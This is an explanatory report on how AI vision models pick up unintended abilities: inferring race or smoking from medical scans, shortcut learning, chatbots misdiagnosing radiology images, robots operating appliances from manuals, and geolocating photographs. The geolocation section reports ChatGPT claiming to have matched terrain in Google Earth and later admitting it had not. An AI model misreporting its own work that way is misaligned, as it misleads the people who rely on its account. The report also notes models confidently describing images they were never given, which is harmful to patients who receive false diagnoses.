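In the experiment most relevant to unplanned uses, Banerjee and colleagues trained a model to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and attached a small classifier that predicted race from the model's internal numbers. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients. The same test on a model trained to recognise individual patients gave 0.83. Both models had therefore preserved information about race, although they were trained for other purposes. Banerjee and colleagues think diagnostic models probably also use this information, but their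 experiment doesn't establish that, because a model can contain information that has no effect on its diagnoses. To find out, a hospital would have to compare the model's errors between groups.

### Shortcut learning

A model learns a shortcut when it scores well by using a feature that accompanies the disease in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half from patients with pneumonia. For patients too ill to leave their beds, staff use a portable machine that leaves a small mark on the image. The mark appears on 90% of the images with pneumonia and 10% of the others. A sign of pneumonia in the lungs appears on 75% of the images with pneumonia and 25% of the others.

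A model that uses only the mark is right for 900 of 1,000 images, while one that uses only the lungs is right for 750. Combining the two doesn't help if they occur independently within the pneumonia and non-pneumonia groups. When an image has the lung sign but no mark, the sign triples the odds of pneumonia and the missing mark divides them by nine, so "no pneumonia" is still the best guess. Training will therefore produce a model that follows the mark every time, and it will be 90% accurate when tested on more images from the same hospital.

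At a second hospital, staff use the portable machine for half of the patients with pneumonia and half of those without. The model's accuracy there is 50%, no better than chance. The model that used the lungs would still be right 75% of the time, but the first hospital would have rejected it as the less accurate of the two.

Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in RETFound. When they tested it on UK Biobank, its AUC for stroke fell by 0.16 with retinal photographs (from 0.75 to about 0.59) and by 0.19 with OCT scans. The cameras and the patients' ages and ethnicities differed from those at Moorfields, and any of these differences could explain the fall.

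The RETFound paper also examines age as a possible shortcut, since older people have more heart attacks and a retina shows a person's age. It compares the same group of heart-attack patients, whose average age was 72.1, with four control groups of different ages. When the controls were 5.3 years younger on average, a formula that used only age reached an AUC of 0.63, higher than two of the networks compared with RETFound. RETFound's own score stayed stable as the age gap narrowed, so the model was using more than age.

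One objection is that these hidden signals may only be confounds, meaning other differences between groups that happen to accompany the trait. The model by Poplin and colleagues may predict heart attacks largely by indirectly estimating age and blood pressure. Models that predict race might be detecting differences in machines or settings, if hospitals use different ones for different patients.

Banerjee and colleagues also ran their tests at other hospitals, where a quirk of one hospital's equipment should not help, and the scores for Black patients barely changed. In two of their collections, patients of all races had also been through the same imaging rooms and procedures. These results are good evidence against local quirks, but they do less to rule out a difference that exists throughout American medicine, because all the hospitals in the study were American. If technicians across the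 country tended to position or expose some patients differently, the signal would pass all of these tests. Data from other countries would be a better check.

The objection also matters less for privacy than for medicine. A doctor needs a signal that reflects the disease, because otherwise the prediction will fail when equipment changes, but someone who wants to learn a patient's race can use any signal that works on the scans at hand.

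### General-purpose models as radiologists

The models described so far learned from scans with known answers. General-purpose chatbots also accept these scans and return a diagnosis in words. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues surveyed ten radiologists and trainees in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) and found that many already used such chatbots on difficult cases.

One test of diagnosis from medical images has 50 cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Two radiologists chose difficult cases in which the image alone was enough for one definite diagnosis. Each reader or model received a single image with no medical history and had to name the diagnosis, with half a point for a partly correct answer. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. Among the models, GPT-5 scored highest at 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%, OpenAI's o3 at 23%, Grok-4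 at 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 1%. In a separate test, giving GPT-5 more time to reason raised its score from 25% to 26% and its average response time from 10 to 66 seconds.

Datta and colleagues sorted the errors by reading the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote before each answer. Some were errors of perception. For example, it missed a swelling where a ureter enters the bladder and reported cysts in both kidneys, though the kidneys were normal. Others were errors of interpretation, as when it identified a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder. It also stopped too early, settling on the first diagnosis that fitted one part of the image. In one chest X-ray, it described overinflated lungs and then called the image normal.

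Such categories are partly a matter of judgement. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a separate study of chest X-rays, two raters sorted 22 cases by likely cause and agreed on seven. Nearly all the cases were wrong answers from AI systems.

Models improved quickly after that. In November 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Google's new model in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The model scored 51% through its web page and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface. The claim that it surpassed trainees is doubtful, however, because the original study's trainee scores are inconsistent. The study reports 45% overall, but 57% for CT, 58% for MRI and 53% for X-rays, which average about 56% over the 50 cases. If the scores by scan type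 are right, the overall figure is wrong and Gemini 3 Pro roughly equalled the trainees.

The 2026 version of the test also measures whether a model reports less confidence when it may be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists. Each answer comes with a confidence level. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that answers every case with full confidence and is right 60% of the time would score 60 − 40, or 20% of the maximum. A model that answers only half the cases, also with full confidence, and gets 80% of them right, would score 40 − 10, or 30%, despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

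The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on this measure, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Open-weight models and those built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to run a private model inside a hospital so that patients' scans need not leave the building.

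In a smaller test from October 2026, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 real patient cases. They report that the models stop reading an image at the first finding, which resembles GPT-5's tendency to stop too early. They chose cases with features known to mislead models, so the test is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary practice. One of the researchers works for FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to have their models tested on the unpublished cases.

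### When the score does not depend on the image

Many medical benchmarks give models more text with each image than RadLE does, and models can exploit that text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing scans and skin photographs, 200 times for each type. It named diseases more often than it called the image normal or declined to answer, and its frequent answers included melanoma and a severe kind of heart attack. A patient whose image fails to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

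Asadi and colleagues then ran six established tests with and without images. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images, and medical tests were among the most affected. The combined GLM-5.2 model kept about 74%. These percentages somewhat overstate the problem, because random guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right.

A small language model that cannot process images beat every leading multimodal model on new questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The researchers had fine-tuned it on the text of the test's practice questions, and it had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written, which is another example of shortcut learning. This discredits the test more than it discredits the other models, because they had not trained on those questions in the same way.

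Testing a model without the image is therefore an easy way to check any claim about medical vision. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* did this with models from late 2025. Images made no statistically significant difference to GPT-5.1's score and gave the Claude models a modest gain. Gemini 3 Pro read images better than its predecessor, which had already shown that ability. Two models could pass the same examination, one by using the images and the other by relying on the text, but the second would be of little use with a scan that has no written description.

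The human benchmark in these comparisons is also uncertain. In one part of the chest X-ray study, three board-certified radiologists read 80 images that each contained a finding, and scored 81%, 74% and 59%. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers had selected the images based on how four AI systems answered them, so radiologists would probably agree more on ordinary ones. Still, whether a model matches "radiologists" can depend heavily on which radiologists took part.

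### From test scores to patients

None of these tests measured whether patients lived longer, had fewer unnecessary procedures or were treated sooner. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it is new to the doctor, the doctor believes it and a treatment exists. A false diagnosis can lead to further scans, anxiety and surgery. RadLE also leaves out the patient's history and earlier scans, which radiologists normally use, and it contains only difficult cases.

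The benefit depends on the care the patient would otherwise receive. A model that is right half the time on difficult scans offers little to a hospital whose radiologists are right 83% of the time. It might help someone with no access to a radiologist, but that person is the least able to notice a mistake stated with confidence. A trial to measure the benefit would have to randomly assign patients or doctors to use the model or go without it, then count missed diseases and needless treatments.

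Regular use of AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. The Decoder describes a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancer. The doctors' detection rate without AI was 28.4% before they became used to AI assistance and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop. If the effect is real, a test that compares a doctor using AI with the same doctor working alone will overstate the benefit, because part of the difference comes from skill the doctor has lost.

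### Traits that patients did not disclose

Networks that could detect heart disease early from a retinal photograph can also reveal things a patient chose not to disclose. The networks of Poplin and colleagues estimated smoking and ethnicity as well as blood pressure. An insurer with access to an applicant's eye scan could use such a network to check the applicant's claim not to smoke. The patient agreed only to an eye examination and has no way of knowing what else the image reveals. These traits can still be estimated after the patient's name is removed from the file.

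An AUC of 0.71 for predicting smoking from retinal images would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of lying about whether they smoke. It may be good enough for setting insurance prices, because an insurer that charges thousands of people slightly more or less can profit even if the prediction is often wrong about individuals. Doctors need accuracy for each patient, which predictions of systemic health from retinal images do not yet offer.

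Building such a tool takes few resources. Zhou and colleagues published RETFound so that others could adapt it, and fine-tuning it on 1,000 images took them about 1.2 hours on one modest graphics processor. A hospital with few specialists can adapt it to screen for a disease it sees often. Anyone with retinal images and records of some other trait can use the same procedure to try to predict that trait. Medical-device law and bans on inferring sensitive traits restrict some of these uses, but the information that makes them possible remains in the images.

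Concealing race from diagnostic models is also unlikely to protect patients, because so many parts of an image reveal it. Banerjee and colleagues recommend checking models for racial bias and training them to produce equal results across groups. Both steps require a record of each patient's race, which some patients will have declined to give. To protect these patients from discrimination too, a hospital could predict their race from their scans, but it would then be inferring information they had chosen to withhold.

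## Robots that read manuals to operate machines

Operating a machine requires more of a model than naming a diagnosis from a scan. The model has to find the controls, use them in the right order and notice when the machine does something unexpected. Researchers have tested whether vision-language models can operate unfamiliar appliances using only the user manual and a view of the control panel. These models also combine perception with knowledge from text, but much of that knowledge comes from the manual supplied with the task.

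*Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ApBot, a system for robots that help people at home. It relies mainly on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, used without further training. ApBot has GPT-4o write a small program that imitates the appliance, then uses the program to work out which buttons to press. A simpler design would show GPT-4o the panel and ask which button to press next.

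### From a manual to a state machine

The program describes the appliance as a state machine, which is a list of the conditions a device can be in and the rules for moving between them:

M = ⟨S, A, T, S_g⟩

S is the set of states. Each state gives a value to every setting, for example power on, menu at White Rice and timer at 0 minutes. A is the set of actions available on the control panel. T is the transition rule, s′ = T(s, a), which gives the new state s′ after action a in state s. S_g is the set of goal states, which satisfy the user's instruction. If the user asks only for a 30-minute timer, every state with the timer at 30 minutes is a goal, whatever the other settings are.

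Zhang and colleagues found that most actions either go straight to a fixed state, such as pressing "Menu" to open the menu, or move a setting to its next value, such as pressing "+". GPT-4o receives the manual and some examples, then writes out the states, actions and transitions in that order. Automatic checks then look for mistakes, such as a setting that no action changes, and GPT-4o has up to three attempts to fix them.

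ApBot also has to link each action to a place on the panel, a step called grounding. Three existing programs search a photograph of the panel: one outlines distinct regions, one looks for buttons, dials and switches, and one finds printed text. They often draw boxes around the same button. When two boxes overlap by more than 85% of their combined area, ApBot keeps the one with the higher confidence. Vision-language models then reject boxes that contain no control and match the rest to actions. ApBot drops any action without a matching box, and every task that needs that action fails.

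Finally, ApBot groups presses into larger steps called macro actions. For instance, one macro action may set the menu to long-grain rice by pressing the menu button and turning a dial. GPT-4o chooses the macro actions and their order, and ordinary code calculates how many presses each one needs.

### Setting a timer for 30 minutes

One test instruction is to set a rice cooker's delay timer to 30 minutes, set its menu to White Rice, and start cooking. If the manual said to press "+" until the desired time appears, without giving the step size, and GPT-4o assumed one minute per press, ApBot would press "+" 30 times before checking the display.

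Suppose also that this timer behaves like an example in the paper, where each press adds 10 minutes and the display returns to 0 after 60. It has seven values, so 30 presses take it round four times and two steps further, to 20 minutes. ApBot compares this with the 30 minutes it expected and concludes that its rule is wrong. It then keeps pressing until a value repeats: 30, 40, 50, 60, 0, 10, 20. It passes the target on the way because it is mapping the whole cycle. GPT-4o uses this record to correct the rule, and the code calculates the presses again:

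n = ((goal − current) / step) mod K

K is the number of values, and "mod K" means the remainder after dividing by K. The answer from 20 minutes is one press. ApBot would have needed three presses if it had started with the right rule, but it used 38. The extra presses do no harm on a rice cooker, but they could if each one dispensed a chemical or moved a blade.

### Results on 300 instructions

Zhang and colleagues simulated 30 real appliances, five of each of six types, and wrote ten instructions for each. The instructions for a dehumidifier involve one setting, while those for a washing machine involve six. Each task had a limit of 25 macro actions, not counting exploratory presses, and succeeded if every requested setting was correct at the end.

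They compared ApBot with two simpler systems, in which a vision-language model read the manual and chose each action itself. One worked from a picture of the panel with the possible controls marked, and the other from ApBot's list of actions already matched to controls. They also removed parts of ApBot one at a time. The table shows the percentage of successful tasks:

| Appliance (settings per task) | ApBot | Model with picture | Model with matched actions | ApBot without state machine | ApBot without calculated presses | ApBot without correction |
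|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumidifier (1) | 98 | 80 | 96 | 98 | 84 | 84 |
| Bottle washer (2) | 100 | 46 | 74 | 88 | 80 | 74 |
| Rice cooker (3) | 96 | 40 | 74 | 72 | 46 | 26 |
| Microwave oven (4) | 86 | 22 | 32 | 76 | 32 | 32 |
| Bread maker (5) | 88 | 22 | 34 | 58 | 46 | 0 |
| Washing machine (6) | 90 | 32 | 52 | 56 | 22 | 0 |
| Average | 93 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 52 | 36 |

The test was easier than real use in two ways. The researchers extracted the labelled diagram of the panel and the step-by-step instructions from each manual beforehand. The simulators also reported each new setting in words, so ApBot never had to read a display.

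Zhang and colleagues examined 18 failures. In 15, the state machine or the goal was wrong, and in the other three, ApBot matched an action to the wrong place. ApBot had the most trouble with touch-sensitive panels and with buttons that had only an icon and no visible edge.

ApBot also controlled a robot arm in demonstrations on a real blender, induction cooker and water dispenser. A depth camera locates the button and the direction it faces, and the gripper pushes 0.1 cm past the button's surface. The published success rates for these three appliances come from simulators that showed pictures of the displays. ApBot completed 27 of 30 instructions, and the vision-language model working directly from pictures completed 25. ApBot did better than the model on the cooker and worse on the water dispenser. The structured approach had little advantage on these simple appliances.

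### Why the structured model did better

A model that chooses every action itself has to keep track of which settings it has changed, what mode the appliance is in and what each button does in that mode. Zhang and colleagues found that such models skipped steps, stopped early and invented details. Errors compound over several settings. If errors are independent, a model with 80% accuracy per setting has a 26% chance of getting six settings all right, and one with 98% accuracy has an 89% chance. The results for washing machines were close to these figures, at 32% and 90%, although the appliances also differ in other ways.

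The state machine accounts for only part of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues removed it but kept the code that calculates presses, the system still succeeded 75% of the time. When they kept the state machine and let the language model, which unlike ordinary code can lose count, decide the presses, success fell to 52%.

Correction mattered most to ApBot's performance. Without it, ApBot failed all 100 tasks on bread makers and washing machines, and overall it did no better than the vision-language model working from pictures. GPT-4o's first state machine for a complicated appliance therefore nearly always contained an error. The advantage of a state machine is that its errors are specific. For example, a wrong step size is one number in one rule, and a few button presses can reveal the right value.

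The comparison shows only that structure helped models of the same generation as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A newer vision-language model might not need this help. Newer models did poorly in later tests, but those tests also used harder tasks.

### Appliances with doors, knobs and food

*Scaling Manual-Grounded Appliance Manipulation with Data Synthesis and Unified Planning* (Long, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses RealAppliance-Bench, a set of 100 detailed digital copies of real appliances with their manuals. Tasks can require a robot to pick up objects, put them in the appliance, turn a knob by a particular angle and wait. When models had to write the whole plan in advance, GPT-5 succeeded at 1.2% of tasks, ApBot at 2.1% and the best existing model at 2.7%.

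They responded by training a model for the job. They collected 2,120 manuals, and human annotators checked a map of each appliance's states. A program then picked a starting state and a goal and filled in a plan template to connect them, which produced 53,854 tasks with about eight steps each. They fine-tuned an open-weight vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on this data to create AppliancePlan. It succeeded at 31.4% of the planning tasks, which all involved appliances that were not in its training data. Operating appliances is a planned use of AppliancePlan but was not a planned use of the general model it was built from. The training took 96 GPU-hours, which many university groups can afford.

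On a real robot arm, AppliancePlan completed 24 of 60 tasks with six appliances, while GPT-5 and ApBot completed two each. The researchers first built a 3D computer model of each appliance so that the robot could work out the appliance's exact position.

ApBot's fall from 93% to 2.1% has several likely causes. It was not designed to open doors, load food or turn a knob by a given angle. The planning test also gave it no feedback, and in the original experiments ApBot without correction failed every task on the most complicated appliances. The real-robot trials did provide feedback, so the missing skills are a better explanation for the results there. The low score also comes from tests run by a rival group, and one of the group's figures looks wrong because ApBot's rate of complete success on the coffee machine is higher than its average rate of task completion. Together, the two studies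 suggest that ApBot operates button panels well but struggles with much of the rest of the job.

AppliancePlan also benefited much less from correction. It succeeded at 28.1% of tasks when it could revise its plan as it went along, and at 31.4% when it could not.

### Furniture and LEGO

Assembly manuals consist mostly of pictures. In *Manual2Skill*, Tie, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o pages from IKEA manuals and an image of the loose parts, labeled with numbers. GPT-4o worked out which parts go together at each step. A second model, which the researchers trained on drawings of chairs, tables and lamps, estimated the position and angle of every part, and a standard planning program searched for a path that avoided collisions.

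In simulation, the system assembled 29 of 50 pieces of furniture, compared with 15 for a simpler method. Each piece had six parts or fewer, and the simulation moved the parts without a robot. The most common cause of failure was that GPT-4o misidentified which parts belonged together. The second model placed 87% of chair parts correctly, but only 24% of lamp parts and 18% of table parts.

Tie and colleagues then had two robot arms assemble four real IKEA products, with ten attempts at each. On average, the robots completed 60% of the steps for a stool, 68% for a chair, 80% for a shelf and 85% for a box. People pushed the parts together by hand because the system couldn't sense force, which insertion requires. People also cropped the manual's drawings to remove distractions such as nails and human figures. Even when the researchers supplied the exact position of every part, the robots completed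 only 73% to 90% of the steps. The remaining failures came mainly from awkward grips and from paths blocked by the arm or nearby objects, problems that better reading of the manual wouldn't fix.

*JARVIS*, a test published in October 2026, leaves more of the work to the model. A simulated robot arm receives a manual, a view of the table and a partly built LEGO set, and has to add between 1 and 29 bricks. The score, out of 100, combines how accurately the robot places the bricks with how many end up near the right place. It is not a success rate, and it is generous because a brick within 5 cm of its target counts as placed.

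Nine models wrote programs to control the arm. They averaged 7.9 points with only basic robot controls and 14.7 with ready-made functions for grasping and placing a brick. With those functions, DeepSeek-V4.1 scored highest at 17.4, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17. Most of the nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, though DeepSeek-V4.1 was new at the time and barely led.

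Longer tasks were much harder. Three of the strongest models averaged 40 points when adding one or two bricks to a small structure, 18 when adding three to five, and 4 when adding six or more to a large structure. Much of the difficulty was in planning. In a separate planning test, the best model identified only 65 of the 259 steps in the manuals.

The models also recovered poorly from mistakes. On 25 tasks that the researchers had deliberately disturbed, attempts at recovery raised the average score only from 54.7 to 55.1. When Gemini 3 Pro worked in stages and reviewed its own results, its score fell from 17.1 to 12.8 in the first round. With lessons from other tasks, it scored 18.6.

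The difference from ApBot probably comes from the kind of error. An appliance's display shows the exact value of the wrong setting, and further button presses usually cycle through all the values again. A misplaced brick may have shifted, tilted or knocked something else over, and the model must judge this from an overhead picture. Feedback helps most when it identifies the error precisely and the machine allows another try.

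### Laboratory equipment and a robot dog

A computer can control some machines directly, without a robot to press buttons on a panel. In 2023 Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4, in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. Coscientist searched the documentation of a liquid-handling robot, wrote code to control it and carried out two well-known types of chemical reaction. At one point it used the wrong command for a device that heats and shakes samples. It consulted the documentation again, corrected the code and continued.

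This resembles ApBot's correction of the timer, except that Coscientist used an error message instead of a display. Coscientist did not have to find or push buttons, so it avoided the grounding and force problems that limited the other robots. People still moved the sample plates between devices. Coscientist also worked mainly from text, so it is evidence about reading documentation, not about vision.

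Anthropic's Project Fetch, published in 2025, measured how much the company's model, Claude, helped people program a robot. Two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. That team finished seven of eight tasks, and the other finished six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, since the information available online was confusing.

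This study measures uplift directly, but with only one team in each group, a single skilled or lucky member could account for the difference. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. The finding about connecting is still useful because it suggests that a model may help most with the tedious work of getting unfamiliar equipment to respond at all.

### What carries over to other machines

Some parts of these systems do not depend on the appliance. Models have turned instructions into ordered steps for kitchen appliances, furniture and a liquid-handling robot. GPT-4o produced correct assembly plans for a toy car axle, a model aircraft and a robotic arm in all five attempts at each, although the researchers drew two of the three manuals themselves. ApBot and Coscientist each corrected a mistaken command based on its result.

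It is reasonable to infer that the same method would work on a centrifuge, an industrial oven or a machine tool if it has labelled buttons, a clear display and a complete manual, because its control panel would then differ little from a washing machine's. None of the four robot studies tested this.

Hardware is the first limit. ApBot could not use touchscreens or open doors, and Manual2Skill could not fasten a screw. A model that only gives advice avoids this limit because a person at the machine does the physical work. A model can also avoid it by controlling the machine through a computer interface, so an expensive automated instrument may be easier for a model to run than a cheap one with knobs.

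The appliance studies gave the robot the machine, the right manual and everything else it needed for the task. Someone who wants to misuse industrial equipment may lack the machine, the materials, a password or a key, and a robot that reads the manual doesn't provide them. The robot also helps such a person less than its success rate might lead one to expect, because the person could read the manual too. It would help more if the person couldn't understand the manual's language or couldn't reach the controls. Many of the disabled people whom a home robot could help can't reach the controls either.

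Kitchens and factories differ most in their tolerance for error. ApBot learns a timer's steps by running through all its values, which assumes that trying a value is harmless and that the values cycle. On a furnace or a press, one wrong value could destroy the material or injure someone. A cautious operator would have to forbid this exploration, but ApBot's success rate fell from 93% to 36% without correction. An accurate simulator would let the robot explore safely, but someone who knows the machine would have to build it.

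Long processes also require high reliability at each step. A 93% success rate may be good enough for a home robot, since its user can repeat an instruction that failed. But a robot with that rate would complete a process of ten such tasks only 48% of the time, assuming errors are independent and no task can be repeated. Manuals also leave out much of what experienced operators know, such as how a normal run looks and why a batch has failed. Diagnosing a failed experiment is a separate ability, and a good score at operating the equipment is weak evidence of it.

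## Working out where a photograph was taken

Geolocation means using what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. Journalists and fact-checkers usually do it by comparing the buildings, roads and hills in the picture with satellite maps, which is slow. CLIP could pick the right country about a third of the time. Researchers later built systems on CLIP that narrowed the answer to a region or a city, and general-purpose models now do the same without special training.

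### How PIGEON turns a picture into coordinates

*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a geolocation system built at Stanford University. The idea came from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a scene from Google Street View and mark its position on a map. The system takes four pictures that together cover the full circle around one spot. CLIP's vision encoder turns each picture into an embedding, and the system averages the four embeddings.

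Earlier researchers had found that neural networks are poor at predicting latitude and longitude directly, so PIGEON chooses among 2,203 areas called geocells. Many older systems used rectangular cells, whose edges don't match anything on the ground. PIGEON's cells follow administrative boundaries, because road markings and signs often change at a border and many borders run along rivers or mountains. A program merges neighbouring districts until each cell has enough training pictures, but never merges across a national border. It then splits districts with many pictures around the places where the pictures cluster.

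Ordinary classification training treats all wrong cells alike, so choosing the cell next door costs as much as choosing one on another continent. Haas and colleagues replaced the usual label, which is 1 for the right cell and 0 for the rest, with one that depends on distance:

y_i = exp(−[d(g_i, x) − d(g*, x)] / 75)

Here x is the true location, g_i is the centre of cell i, g* is the centre of the correct cell, and d is the distance in kilometres over the Earth's surface. The correct cell always gets a label of 1. If the true location is 30 km from the centre of its own cell, a neighbouring cell whose centre is 60 km away gets 0.67. A cell whose centre is 330 km away gets 0.02, and one on another continent gets almost 0.

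If p_i is the probability that the model gives to cell i, the loss is

L = −Σ_i y_i log p_i

Two models might both give the correct cell a probability of 0.5. The first gives 0.4 to the neighbouring cell and 0.1 to a cell on another continent, while the second gives 0.1 to the neighbouring cell and 0.4 to the distant one. Ordinary training would assign both a loss of 0.69. With the distance-aware labels, the first has a loss of 1.31 and the second 2.24, so training favours the model whose mistakes are nearby.

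Haas and colleagues also gave CLIP's encoder more caption training before they taught the system to choose cells. They generated the captions from map data. A caption might name the region, describe the climate, or state that people there drive on the left.

In the last step, PIGEON refines its estimate by comparing the new picture's embedding with groups of training pictures from each of the five most probable cells. It combines these similarities with the cell probabilities to choose a group, then outputs the coordinates of the most similar training location in that group, so it can only output one of the 100,000 places in its training data.

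Haas and colleagues measured how much each part contributed by removing the parts one after another and testing on 5,000 new Street View locations:

| Version | Right country | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder, one picture, ordinary labels | 72.1% | 148 km | 1.3% |
| With distance-aware labels | 74.7% | 131 km | 0.9% |
| With four pictures | 87.6% | 61 km | 1.1% |
| With new cells and more caption training | 91.1% | 50 km | 1.3% |
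| Full system, with refinement | 92.0% | 44 km | 5.4% |

The first row is the most relevant to unplanned uses. In that version, the researchers left CLIP's encoder unchanged and trained only a simple layer on top of it. The system still found the right country for 72% of the locations, so the encoder already captured much of the information that PIGEON needed. The largest single gain came from giving the system views in all directions.

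PIGEON located photographs much more accurately in towns than in the countryside. Its median error was below 10 km for the most densely populated fifth of the locations. Its predictions were least certain for tunnels, forests, open water, dark scenes and indoor pictures. Attention maps for two of the test locations highlighted plants, road markings, utility poles and signs. Online guides teach GeoGuessr players to look at the same features, though PIGEON was not explicitly trained to use them.

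The researchers then had PIGEON play 458 matches against people who did not know they were playing a program. It did better than the game's Champion Division, the top 0.01% of players. It also won all six games against one of the world's best professionals.

A second model, PIGEOTTO, takes a single photograph of any kind. Haas and colleagues trained it on about 4.5 million pictures from Flickr and Wikipedia. Its median error was 333 km on one standard set of Flickr photographs, and it placed 10.5% of them within 1 km of their true location. They also tested it on Street View scenes, 92% of which were more than 100 metres from any of its Flickr training pictures. Its median error on these was 415 km, compared with roughly 2,500 km for the best earlier system. A model that had only memorised places could not have done this, so PIGEOTTO must have learned clues that carry over to new places.

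### The decision to withhold the weights

Haas and colleagues published their code but not the models' weights, citing the risk of misuse. They wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first leading geolocation paper in five years without military funding, and that military uses deserved particular scrutiny. They also considered the danger limited for now, because neither their system nor any other could reliably find the right street.

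Withholding the weights probably did little more than delay the spread of similar models. PIGEON began as a class project, and its training used at most four graphics processors at once. Another group with the published method and a collection of geotagged pictures could have built a similar model. Others have since released such models openly. The Decoder reports that GeoVista, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, named the right city for 72% of ordinary photographs and 79% of panoramas. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 79% of all the pictures in that test and GPT-5 for 67%.

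### How general-purpose models find a place

People who are good at this task combine many weak clues. For example, Radu Casapu, a city planning student, located a picture of a country road this way (Georgia Tech, 2026). A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which pointed to northern Portugal or Galicia in Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, as they often are in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia.

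A vision-language model can work out a location in a similar way, by combining perception with world knowledge. Developers don't have to supply a list of the world's signposts, because the travel writing, botany and local news in the model's training data already contain the facts.

An example in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) shows how much locating a photograph depends on knowledge of places. The company gave three of its models a photograph of a pub called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town. The two weaker models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, also read the sign correctly, which was the easy part, but the name led them to a better-known Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 incoherently answered Melbourne, which is in Australia.

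Models that can search the web do so in different ways. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test by fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), included a photograph of the coast of Chile. ChatGPT identified a pier and found a Chilean government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and boathouses in a particular bay. Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form where strong, moist wind crosses mountains near a coast. The fact-checkers use both approaches. They note that searching works well when a picture contains something man-made, but can also accumulate material that supports a wrong first guess.

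A model's account of its own reasoning is not always reliable. In the same test, models reported using mapping tools, but ChatGPT later reported that it had not really matched the terrain in Google Earth. *GeoRC*, a benchmark built with expert GeoGuessr players, contains 800 expert explanations for 500 Street View scenes. Large commercial models such as Gemini and GPT-5 rivalled the experts at finding the location, but their explanations were worse. Investigators who have to justify a location in public need the explanation as well as the answer.

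Removing the GPS coordinates stored in a photograph's file, a common privacy precaution, doesn't prevent a model from working out where it was taken. False coordinates may not help either. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* describes an experiment in which the player Sam Patterson gave OpenAI's o3 model pictures with fake coordinates. For one of them, o3's response was that the coordinates were in suburban Bangkok but the scene looked like the coffee-growing region of the Andes.

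### Anthropic's test on 6,000 photographs

In September 2026 Anthropic published a larger test of this ability. It used 6,000 geotagged photographs from a public Flickr collection, spread across the continents. The set excluded pictures that nobody could locate, such as drawings and extreme close-ups. The models received no location data and could not use web search or other tools.

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
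|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the others are Anthropic's own. Kimi K3's median error is almost the same as Sonnet 5's, but it placed about 1.7 times as many photographs within 1 km. The median is the error for the middle-ranked photograph, so it doesn't measure how many of the best answers were nearly exact. The last column would matter more to someone who wants to find a house.

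Three years after Haas and colleagues kept their specialised model, PIGEOTTO, private, anyone could download Kimi K3, a general-purpose model with similar ability. PIGEOTTO's median error on Flickr photographs was 333 km, and it placed 10.5% of them within 1 km. That test included pictures that were hopeless to locate, so although Kimi K3 performs in a similar range, neither model is clearly better overall.

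The Flickr photographs had long been public, so the models' training data might have included some of them along with their locations. To check, Anthropic repeated the test with pictures from after the training data ended. The company reports a similar distribution of results, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the performance, but it gives no figures.

### Why GeoGuessr players are only a proxy

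Anthropic concluded that its best models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. It took its human figures from GeoGuessr matches recorded by Haas and colleagues, not from people attempting the same 6,000 photographs. The median error in those matches was 151 km for the Champion Division, 174 km for the Master Division and 1,714 km for the Gold Division.

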